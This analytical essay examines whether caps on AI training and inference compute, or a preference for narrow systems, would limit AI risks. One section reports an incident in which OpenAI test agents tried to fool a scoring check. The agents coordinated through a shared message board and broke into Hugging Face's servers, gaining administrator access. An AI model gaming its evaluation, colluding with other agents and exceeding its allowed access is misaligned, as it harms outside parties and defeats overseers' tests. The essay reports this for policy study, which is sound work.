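*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, reviews estimates of how much pre-training efficiency improves each year and finds values from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It gives a personal best guess of 10-fold once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Models trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take nine years to match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency improved 2-fold a year, and 19 months if it improved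 50-fold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard multiple-choice test. From simple comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Even this estimate may be too high if developers have learned to train for the tests.

Some evidence supports the slow end of the range, but most suggests that a fixed cap would become much less effective within a few years. But all of this evidence comes from a world without a cap, in which the largest training runs kept growing.

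### Whether methods would keep improving under a cap

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to find out by how much. Barnett works at MIRI and would like such limits to succeed.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. They include changes to model design, data preparation and the way thousands of chips share the work. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original publication's experiments, where the publication gave enough detail, and recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was. He then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under various limits.

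Even a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have excluded only about half of the 36 innovations. The result was the same for a limit of eight H100s, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would let people own without monitoring. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows 25,000 times as much for a single model.

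Barnett's limits apply to the combined compute of all the experiments behind an innovation. The caps that MIRI and Aguirre propose apply to each model separately, so they would have excluded even fewer innovations.

The study may greatly underestimate the compute required, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and everything that companies keep secret. It may also overestimate the requirement, because these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that rules based on compute give companies another incentive to get more out of less compute.

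The computation needed to develop an innovation has also been growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a cap at that level might start to slow research. Barnett concludes that compute caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as laws, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft combines its cap with direct restrictions on research.

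Gundlach and colleagues offer the best reason to think that a cap would do more than Barnett's figures suggest. They replaced the improved parts of a small modern transformer with older ones to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten, far short of 22,000.

They then trained a series of transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the typical training scale of 2023, around 10^22 FLOP, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between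 model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered.

At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have made training only 20 times more efficient, or about 1.35 times a year. If efficiency grew that slowly under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, models trained at the cap would take about 21 years to match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The slow rate probably doesn't apply, though a cap would be very successful if it did. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is very large by the standards of these experiments, and at that scale a design with a steeper curve brings a big gain as soon as somebody finds it. The two most important innovations would also have been legal under the MIRI draft. The transformer needed very little compute, and by the rule of 6, Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the draft's monitored band.

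Part of the measured algorithmic progress came from developers moving to ever larger runs, where the transformer's lead over the LSTM is greater, and a cap would stop that move. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might overlook a method whose advantage appears only above the cap, or even one that does worse in small experiments. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so their estimate depends on the trend holding over about five more orders of magnitude.

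Both studies are mainly about algorithms, and better data may matter more. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared model designs and training data from 2019 with later ones to separate the effects of each. The old data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The new data came from the whole web, with a trained program choosing the most useful pages. The data made the larger difference, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

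If Millidge is right, a ban on research into better algorithms would miss much of the progress. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data to some extent, but inspectors would find it hard to tell forbidden research from routine cleaning of text data.

### Help from larger models and later training

A developer can also get more from a capped training run through distillation, which trains a model to imitate one above the cap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. This reduction of more than thirtyfold equals about three years of progress if efficiency triples each year.

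When developers use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, Aguirre's accounting rules would count the teacher's compute as well. The MIRI draft counts new training but leaves existing models in use, so officials would have to forbid developers from using them as teachers. Under a cap, distillation would probably bring large gains at first and smaller ones later, because nobody could legally train a better teacher.

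Post-training adds capability for relatively little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that for pre-training. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With such gains, a model at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler would still leave post-training out of the count, because many developers fine-tune the same model and tracking them all would be impractical. That may be acceptable when compute is used as a filter, since later tests can reveal the extra ability, but no such tests follow a cap.

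GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer building a more capable model with less training compute. It reportedly took less than GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier.

The comparison rests on outside estimates of compute, and GPT-5 relied on long reasoning at run time for its score. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that such reasoning could bring models below a training-compute threshold up to the level of those above it. Still, the case weakens the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. It doesn't mean that large training runs are over, and Transformer's *Where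 have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up pre-training will continue.

Open-weight models show how closely developers with less compute can follow the leaders. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that developers without access to the best chips would be two to three years behind the frontier, and that limits on compute would slow the spread of AI capabilities without stopping it. The delay has sometimes been much shorter. China's DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Training its DeepSeek-R1 model took only about four times the compute that MIRI's cap would allow.

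Catching up is easier than leading. The follower knows that the goal is possible, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the outputs of the leader's model. If everyone had to stay under the same cap, there would be no new leader above it to copy, so the short delay probably overstates how fast a capped world would progress. The delay is better evidence of how fast companies would progress under a national cap, because foreign companies could still lead.

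### What would settle the question

The rate that matters is how much models improve each year at a fixed amount of compute, without help from models above the cap. Nobody has measured this at the relevant scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves faster in large training runs than in small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues used models of at most 29 million parameters.

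A direct test would be to train models with 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, using the best recipe from each of several years. The testers would compare the models on new tasks that no developer could have trained for. They would then repeat the comparison, changing the design, the data and the post-training one at a time and leaving out any data that a larger model had written. At MIRI's price, a dozen of the largest runs would cost about $12 million, which governments and even small companies could afford.

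This would measure past gains but wouldn't show whether researchers could have made them under a cap. To show that, companies would have to disclose their records of failed experiments and how large a training run they needed before they trusted each new method. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers as a start.

If training efficiency at 10^24 FLOP turns out to improve by a factor of 3 or more a year, and most of the innovations behind that gain came from small experiments, models trained under a fixed cap would match those from today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP runs in less than six years. The cap's supporters would need to restrict research as well or keep lowering the cap. If the yearly factor is close to 1.35, or if researchers needed runs far above 10^24 FLOP to find the methods that mattered, a cap could keep models below today's level for decades without a ban on research.

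## Whether limiting the compute that runs a model limits its harm

A cap on training compute doesn't stop people from running existing models. A government worried about these models could also try to limit the compute used to run them, but that is harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. A country would therefore find it very hard to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

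### Reasoning, speed and copies

Someone with spare inference compute can let a model reason for longer about one problem, make it answer faster, or run more copies of it at once.

Longer reasoning helps with problems that a model usually fails to solve, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software. For many of the worst harms, one success is enough. If a model works out how to make a virus more contagious, the person who asked can save and share the answer. A limit on FLOP/s still allows long reasoning, though it may make it slower.

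Speed matters most when somebody is trying to respond. An intruder that gets through a company's network in an hour leaves its defenders much less time than one that needs a week. If nobody is watching, a single slow run of a model can steal the same files as a fast one.

Running more copies of a model increases any harm people do in bulk, such as sending personalised fraud to millions, attacking thousands of companies at once or watching a whole population. More copies also allow more attempts. If a run has one chance in a thousand of breaking into a system, 100 independent runs have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance. But the first run might succeed, and fewer copies can make as many attempts if they have more time.

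The same chips can run fewer copies of a model at higher speed or more copies at lower speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

### How many copies a limit allows

The rule of 2 operations per parameter per token gives the number of copies that a given amount of hardware can run:

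- copies = FLOP/s achieved / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. A model within that range, with 10^11 active parameters, needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a copy producing 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP/s. Fifty tokens a second is about six times as fast as a person thinks, if people think at Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute. At full utilisation, Aguirre's inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow ten million copies, and eight H100s could run about 800.

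Real systems fall well short of this, partly because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that inference achieves between 5 and 30 percent of peak speed. Its last row uses the estimate of OpenAI's total compute in December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Hardware | Copies at full utilisation | Copies at 5 to 30 percent | Human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each |
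|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 800 | 40 to 240 | 8 |
| 100,000 H100s (Aguirre's cap) | 10 million | 500,000 to 3 million | 100,000 |
| 1.74 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI) | 170 million | 9 to 52 million | 1.7 million |

OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and that half was more than eight times Aguirre's cap. Whether the cap would have affected OpenAI depends on what counts as one system. *Keep the Future Human* proposes, in an appendix, counting every computation that could have changed a given output. One customer's chat doesn't affect another's, so a company could serve any number of customers with separate copies of a model, each far below the cap. Copies that exchange messages would count together. But the appendix also suggests approximating this count by the cluster's total speed, which would include every copy running there. Only this stricter version would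 limit the number of unconnected copies.

The last column of the table is based on an estimate from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, of the computing power that would be enough to match what the brain can do. Carlsmith considered four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create.

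The amount of compute needed to match the human brain's abilities is very uncertain. Carlsmith put the chance that it exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent, but if it does, Aguirre's cap would not allow even one human-level mind. Simulating a brain's biology is a different and more demanding task. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites estimates for this from Sandberg and Bostrom, which range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s depending on the level of detail.

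Epoch AI prefers to measure how much human work a model can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. A copy producing 50 tokens a second generates 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours, so it does between half a day and five days of human work in that time. By this measure, chips at Aguirre's cap could do the work of between 270,000 and 16 million people, but only on tasks the model can do.

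Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's actual hardware, which also draws on human thinking speed, was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by Carlsmith's figure gives only about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this a 500-fold difference, but its own numbers give about 70.)

The choice of method greatly affects where a cap should go. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. Suppose a government wanted to prevent any company from running more automated researchers than that. If it counted by brains, it would set the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s. If it counted by tokens, it would need to limit the computation actually performed to between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 500 to 5,000 times below Aguirre's limit.

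### What longer reasoning adds

The nonprofit ARC Prize tests AI models on puzzles and publishes the cost of each result as well as the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows results for the same model at different reasoning levels. Scores improve with more thinking time, but each further increase typically helps less.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on how few actions a system needs, so a player that thinks carefully before each move has an advantage. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares results from two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the test:

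| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| OpenAI's adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| OpenAI's adapter | None | 96.7% | Not given |

With OpenAI's adapter, reasoning closed almost all of the remaining gap to a perfect score, but the adapter itself made a much bigger difference. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games it solved in both setups, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. A fixed inference cap would therefore constrain models less as this kind of software improves, much as a training cap does when training methods improve.

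ARC Prize's competitions show what people can achieve under a very low cap. ARC Prize describes the entries as purpose-built systems with a compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents a task. That buys about nine minutes on one H100 at the price implied by MIRI's estimates. The budget clearly left most of the puzzles out of reach, since people with no training had solved every one.

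The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that if companies rapidly increase the compute they use to run models for customers, this would "derail" governance based on thresholds for training compute, since models below a threshold could match those above it. But an open-weight model is less dangerous if its best performance requires a data centre that the person downloading it doesn't have.

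Ord also expects the first human-level models to have less impact if they need a lot of inference. Suppose such a model used 1,000 times as many tokens per task as the one in the example above. The three million copies that Aguirre's cap allows at 30 percent utilisation would then do only as much work as 3,000 copies of the earlier model. How long this protection lasted would depend on how quickly developers reduced the compute the model needed for each task.

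In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says more cautiously that this kind of scaling would "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models. In both versions, the outcome depends on whether the extra inference serves customers or becomes part of training. A company can run a model for a long time to produce excellent answers, then train the next model to give similar answers quickly. Aguirre's accounting would include that inference in the new model's training compute.

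### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on the effect of running many copies of a model comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well they could break into software using a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store.

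METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and about 1,200 eventually did. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly selected agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

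The agents were trying to fool a program that they expected to check how they had found their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. About 700 joined in all. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. They didn't need the attack to cheat on the test, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and OpenAI had never switched on the check.

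METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some experiments required a group because OpenAI shut each agent down once it submitted its answer. The agent could not see what the scoring program did next, but it could arrange for a report to reach the others. Agents with little of their budget left also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the other agents.

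This conclusion calls for some caution. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents sometimes got in one another's way, and by 13 July they had still not found a general method of fooling the scorer. The investigators also relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to one instance of an unreleased research model. But in METR's timeline, several agents made successive breakthroughs and shared them on the board, so even a leading agent could build on the others' work.

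A limit as high as Aguirre's would not have prevented any of this. 1,200 agents using 10^13 FLOP/s each need 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about one eight-thousandth of his cap. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its models, but the agents would have stayed below the cap even if each had used a thousand times as much compute. Running 1,200 copies of the example model would take between 40 and 240 H100s at realistic utilisation.

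The eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave unmonitored could run only 40 to 240 such agents at once. Four days of work by 1,200 agents would take 240 agents 20 days and 40 agents 120 days. Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days after the break-in, so a slower attack might not have got nearly as far. But the board had only a few dozen members when they worked out the answers to the test. The same eight chips could also run between 300 and 1,800 copies of a model like Trinity Large, which has only 13 billion active parameters, so an attacker who accepted weaker agents could have just as many.

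OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were ones no model had solved. A shorter limit on each run would probably have kept many agents off the board, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out the most the models could do.

Training and instructions may have mattered more than compute. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable size. These shares don't show how likely each model was to join, because OpenAI may have launched many more copies of one than of the other. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall more than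 a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions from its public products. That result is preliminary and OpenAI's own, but such a change takes almost no compute.

### Models on ordinary computers

An inference cap has the least effect on models that people run at home. Qwen3-1.7B, which works on a laptop, needs about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens a second. Aguirre's cap is roughly 600 million times higher, and any cap low enough to prevent this use would also make personal computers illegal. Limits on the largest companies would also miss a good deal of inference elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists smaller developers and people running open-weight models as likely users of much of the compute that frontier labs don't use.

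Models of this size are far weaker than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The concern is about later models of the same size, because small models keep improving and open-weight developers have sometimes caught up with the leaders within months. Barnett warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a government could lose control of inference while it still controlled training.

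Large amounts of inference are easier to control because they take a long time without a large cluster. A laptop producing 50 tokens a second would take more than seven months to generate a billion tokens, while 100,000 H100s running the much larger example model at 30 percent utilisation could do it in about seven seconds. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, running that much might be possible only in large clusters that governments already monitor.

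### Which harms a cap could bound

An inference cap is most likely to limit harms that grow with the amount of work done, such as mass fraud, intrusions into thousands of companies at once, and automated AI research. To limit these, the cap would have to cover whole clusters and would probably need to be far below 10^20 FLOP/s. It would also restrict harmless services that use as much compute, unless regulators could tell harmful uses from harmless ones.

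For a coordinated attack like the one on Hugging Face, a low cap would mainly give defenders more time, which helps little unless they notice the attack and respond. Some harms, such as explaining how to make a weapon, need only one short, competent run. A cap can do almost nothing to prevent these once a model capable of them fits on a cheap machine.

Researchers could test these judgements in a sealed copy of a company's network. They would give one agent a budget of a billion tokens, then divide the same budget among 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, both with and without letting them exchange messages. They would record how far each group got and how long it took, then repeat the trials with larger and smaller budgets and with the best model that runs on a laptop. Such tests would not be cheap, given that METR used about $400,000 of computing credit just to analyse the records of the July incident.

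If connected agents got much further than a single agent with the same budget, limiting how many can work together would reduce the harm, even with no limit on how long each could reason. If the single agent got just as far but took longer, a cap would only delay the attack, and how much the delay helped would depend on how quickly defenders could react. If the laptop model also succeeded within a few days, no practical limit on inference would contain that kind of attack.

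## Whether narrow systems can do the work of general ones

Companies will choose narrow systems without being told to if those systems do a job as well as general ones and cost less. If narrow systems do the job worse, a policy of preferring them means accepting worse performance, and a company or country that breaks the policy gains an advantage over those that keep to it.

### General methods and general systems

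The best-known argument against building human expertise into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power always work best in the end. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off while computers keep getting cheaper.

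Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, although people sometimes take it to mean that general systems will beat narrow ones. The 1997 chess program, one of his examples, could only play chess. His argument is a reason to avoid hand-written rules when building a narrow system, but not a reason to avoid training a network on one task with a great deal of data and compute.

Narrow systems would be at a disadvantage only if learning from many fields made better use of compute than learning from one. Stein's paradox gives some reason to think it might. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that pooling data can help a great deal. Their example is recommendation software, which predicts one person's tastes much better if it also learns from similar people.

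### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will push tool AIs out of the market. A tool AI only gives information, such as a route or a list of promising drugs, and a person decides what to do with it.

Human supervision limits a system's speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the pace. A competitor who removes the supervisor doesn't have this limit. The supervisor may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the human partners at first improved on the program's moves, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

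The other reason is that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it doesn't account for the mistakes the agent makes while learning this.

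This argument is about autonomy, and narrow systems can be autonomous, so a government could accept all of it and still allow narrow agents. But the argument also implies pressure to remove the human checks that many supporters of narrow systems want between one system and the next. That pressure depends on how much time the checks take. In drug development, where trials last for years, a scientist who spends a day approving a file adds very little delay.

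### What a specialist saves

Gwern's proof seems to extend to the range of tasks a system can do, since a general system could in principle do everything a narrow one does. But a wider range takes more compute. A model with 70 billion parameters needs ten times as much compute as one with 7 billion to produce the same amount of text.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition, argues that 1,000 separate narrow networks would probably outperform one general system on a real business or military goal, given equal data, compute and memory. Its reasons are that the general system would need longer training and more checks, and would have to run each answer through a much larger network. The essay offers no experimental evidence.

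El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose a large model is better than a small one at both proving theorems and sorting email. If chips are limited, it still makes sense to give the email to the small model so that the large one can prove theorems. Specialists can therefore be worth having even if a general system beats them at everything. But this is a reason to use both, and a policy that excluded general systems would lose the theorems the large model could have proved.

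In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that AI should specialise. They doubt that even humans are truly general. However, the system they hope for could learn to outperform people at any important task that people do. It might be specialised at any given time, but it would lack the fixed limits that make narrow systems attractive for safety.

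### A specialist in programming contests

OpenAI compared a specialist with a later general model in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialist, o1-ioi, began as a copy of the general reasoning model o1. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing its answers at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI):

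1. Split each problem into subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs for each subtask, and group the programs that produce the same outputs.
3. Score the groups, with penalties for programs that fail tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The general model, o3, had no such procedure. OpenAI had it generate about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. OpenAI also rated the models on problems from the contest website CodeForces.

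| System | CodeForces rating | Better than | IOI score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | 89% of competitors | Not given |
| o1-ioi, without the procedure | 1807 | 93% | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi, with the procedure | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 99.8% | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points out of 600. The specialist scored 362 when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, so it could write programs good enough for gold, but it was bad at picking them out from the rest. The general model had learned its own way to check its work, which was to write a slow, simple program and compare its answers with those of the fast one.

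Specialising o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher. This fits Sutton's pattern, but it isn't a fair test of specialists. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems also had more recent data. A specialist built from o3 might have done even better. o1-ioi also wasn't narrow in the sense that matters for safety, because OpenAI had added a skill to a general model without removing its other abilities.

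### Finance and medicine

In 2023, comparisons with general models made specialized models look like a poor investment. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. GPT-4, which had no special financial training, soon beat it on most of the tests researchers tried. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 with better prompting.

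All of these models are now out of date, but later medical tests have mostly had similar results. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general ones consistently beat medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), which covers the treatment of HIV, medical training gave no advantage except to Google's MedGemma, which often came second. As one explanation, the paper suggests that heavy training on medical text reduces the flexibility a model needs for ambiguous cases.

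These tests compare models that differ in many ways at once. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) has a better design because it compares medical models with the general models they came from. The models answered multiple-choice questions about scientific articles. Scores were often similar, and only one pair showed a statistically significant difference. Extra medical training therefore did little for this kind of reasoning.

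*HealMed* (2026) compared medical and general models on one set of medical questions in several languages. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61 percent, while Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size, averaged 47 percent. Much of that lead may come from reasoning rather than medical specialisation, because HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasons at length before it answers, and another general model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 38 to 58 percent when it was allowed to do so. The general model Claude Sonnet 5 scored over 71 percent.

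Results may differ when tools are tested on doctors' actual questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts ranked OpenEvidence, a tool made for clinicians, above its competitors. Researchers still disagree about which kind of evidence to trust. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both a study that found general models ahead on medical benchmarks and a reply that the study's benchmarks were too limited. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reported that, as of late 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in everyday practice.

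### Proteins and weather

Narrow systems have done best at tasks other than reading and writing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records. In its 2023 tests it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. The tests did not compare it with a general AI, but a chatbot would be a poor substitute. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points. A language model writing one number per token, at 50 tokens a second, would need almost two months to write out a single moment of the forecast.

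Narrow systems will probably continue to do this kind of work for some time. A general system can still use them as tools, for example by getting a forecast from a weather model and then deciding whether to close an airport. Someone who wants only narrow systems would have to leave that decision to a person or another narrow system.

### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) argues that small models, meaning those that run well on ordinary consumer devices, are good enough to replace large ones for most of what agents do. An agent calls a language model repeatedly, often for simple tasks such as sorting a request or filling in a form. A company could record these calls, collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each kind of task, and train a small model to take over that task.

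Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated that specialized models could reliably handle 60, 40 and 70 percent of their calls, but they didn't build those models to test the estimates. They work for Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and their evidence includes several of Nvidia's own small models. It isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit Nvidia more, since small models need fewer chips per call but might lead many more people to use AI. The estimates need outside tests in either case.

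Two such tests appeared in 2026. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. The table compares GPT-5 with the open-weight model that did best overall.

| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Use one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Use two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
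| Choose the next step from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combine several sources and recover from conflicts | 40% | 42% |
| Plan many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60% | 60% |

The open-weight model was 15 times cheaper per completed task on a desktop Mac, and 3 times cheaper on rented chips. The two models differed clearly only on the first and last kinds of task. All of GPT-5's failures in the first row came from one task, where it used words the scoring program didn't recognise. Its advantage in long planning is real but unimpressive, and GPT-5 was no longer a leading model when the test was run. Gemma 4 26B is also larger than most models that Belcak and colleagues would call small. The best model under 10 billion parameters completed 55 percent of the tasks.

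*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim on home-automation software already in use. It divides the software's work into five kinds of call, such as recognising a request, switching a device on and writing code. The best all-round local model showed no statistically significant disadvantage against two Anthropic models in four of the five. In writing code, it scored 80 percent, while the Anthropic models scored 94 and 100.

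They then ran the whole system in a real building, with a person judging the results. Leaving out cases that failed for reasons unrelated to the models, it handled 39 of 43 requests when Anthropic's model did everything, and the same number for 28 percent of the cost when that model only planned and wrote code. With local models alone, it handled 35. Worryingly, when people asked for a device that the building didn't have, some small models operated something else, and one of them did so 87 percent of the time.

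Both tests support a weaker version of the claim, that much of an agent's routine work doesn't need a leading model. But they used small general models without narrowing them, so they provide little evidence about what narrow systems can do.

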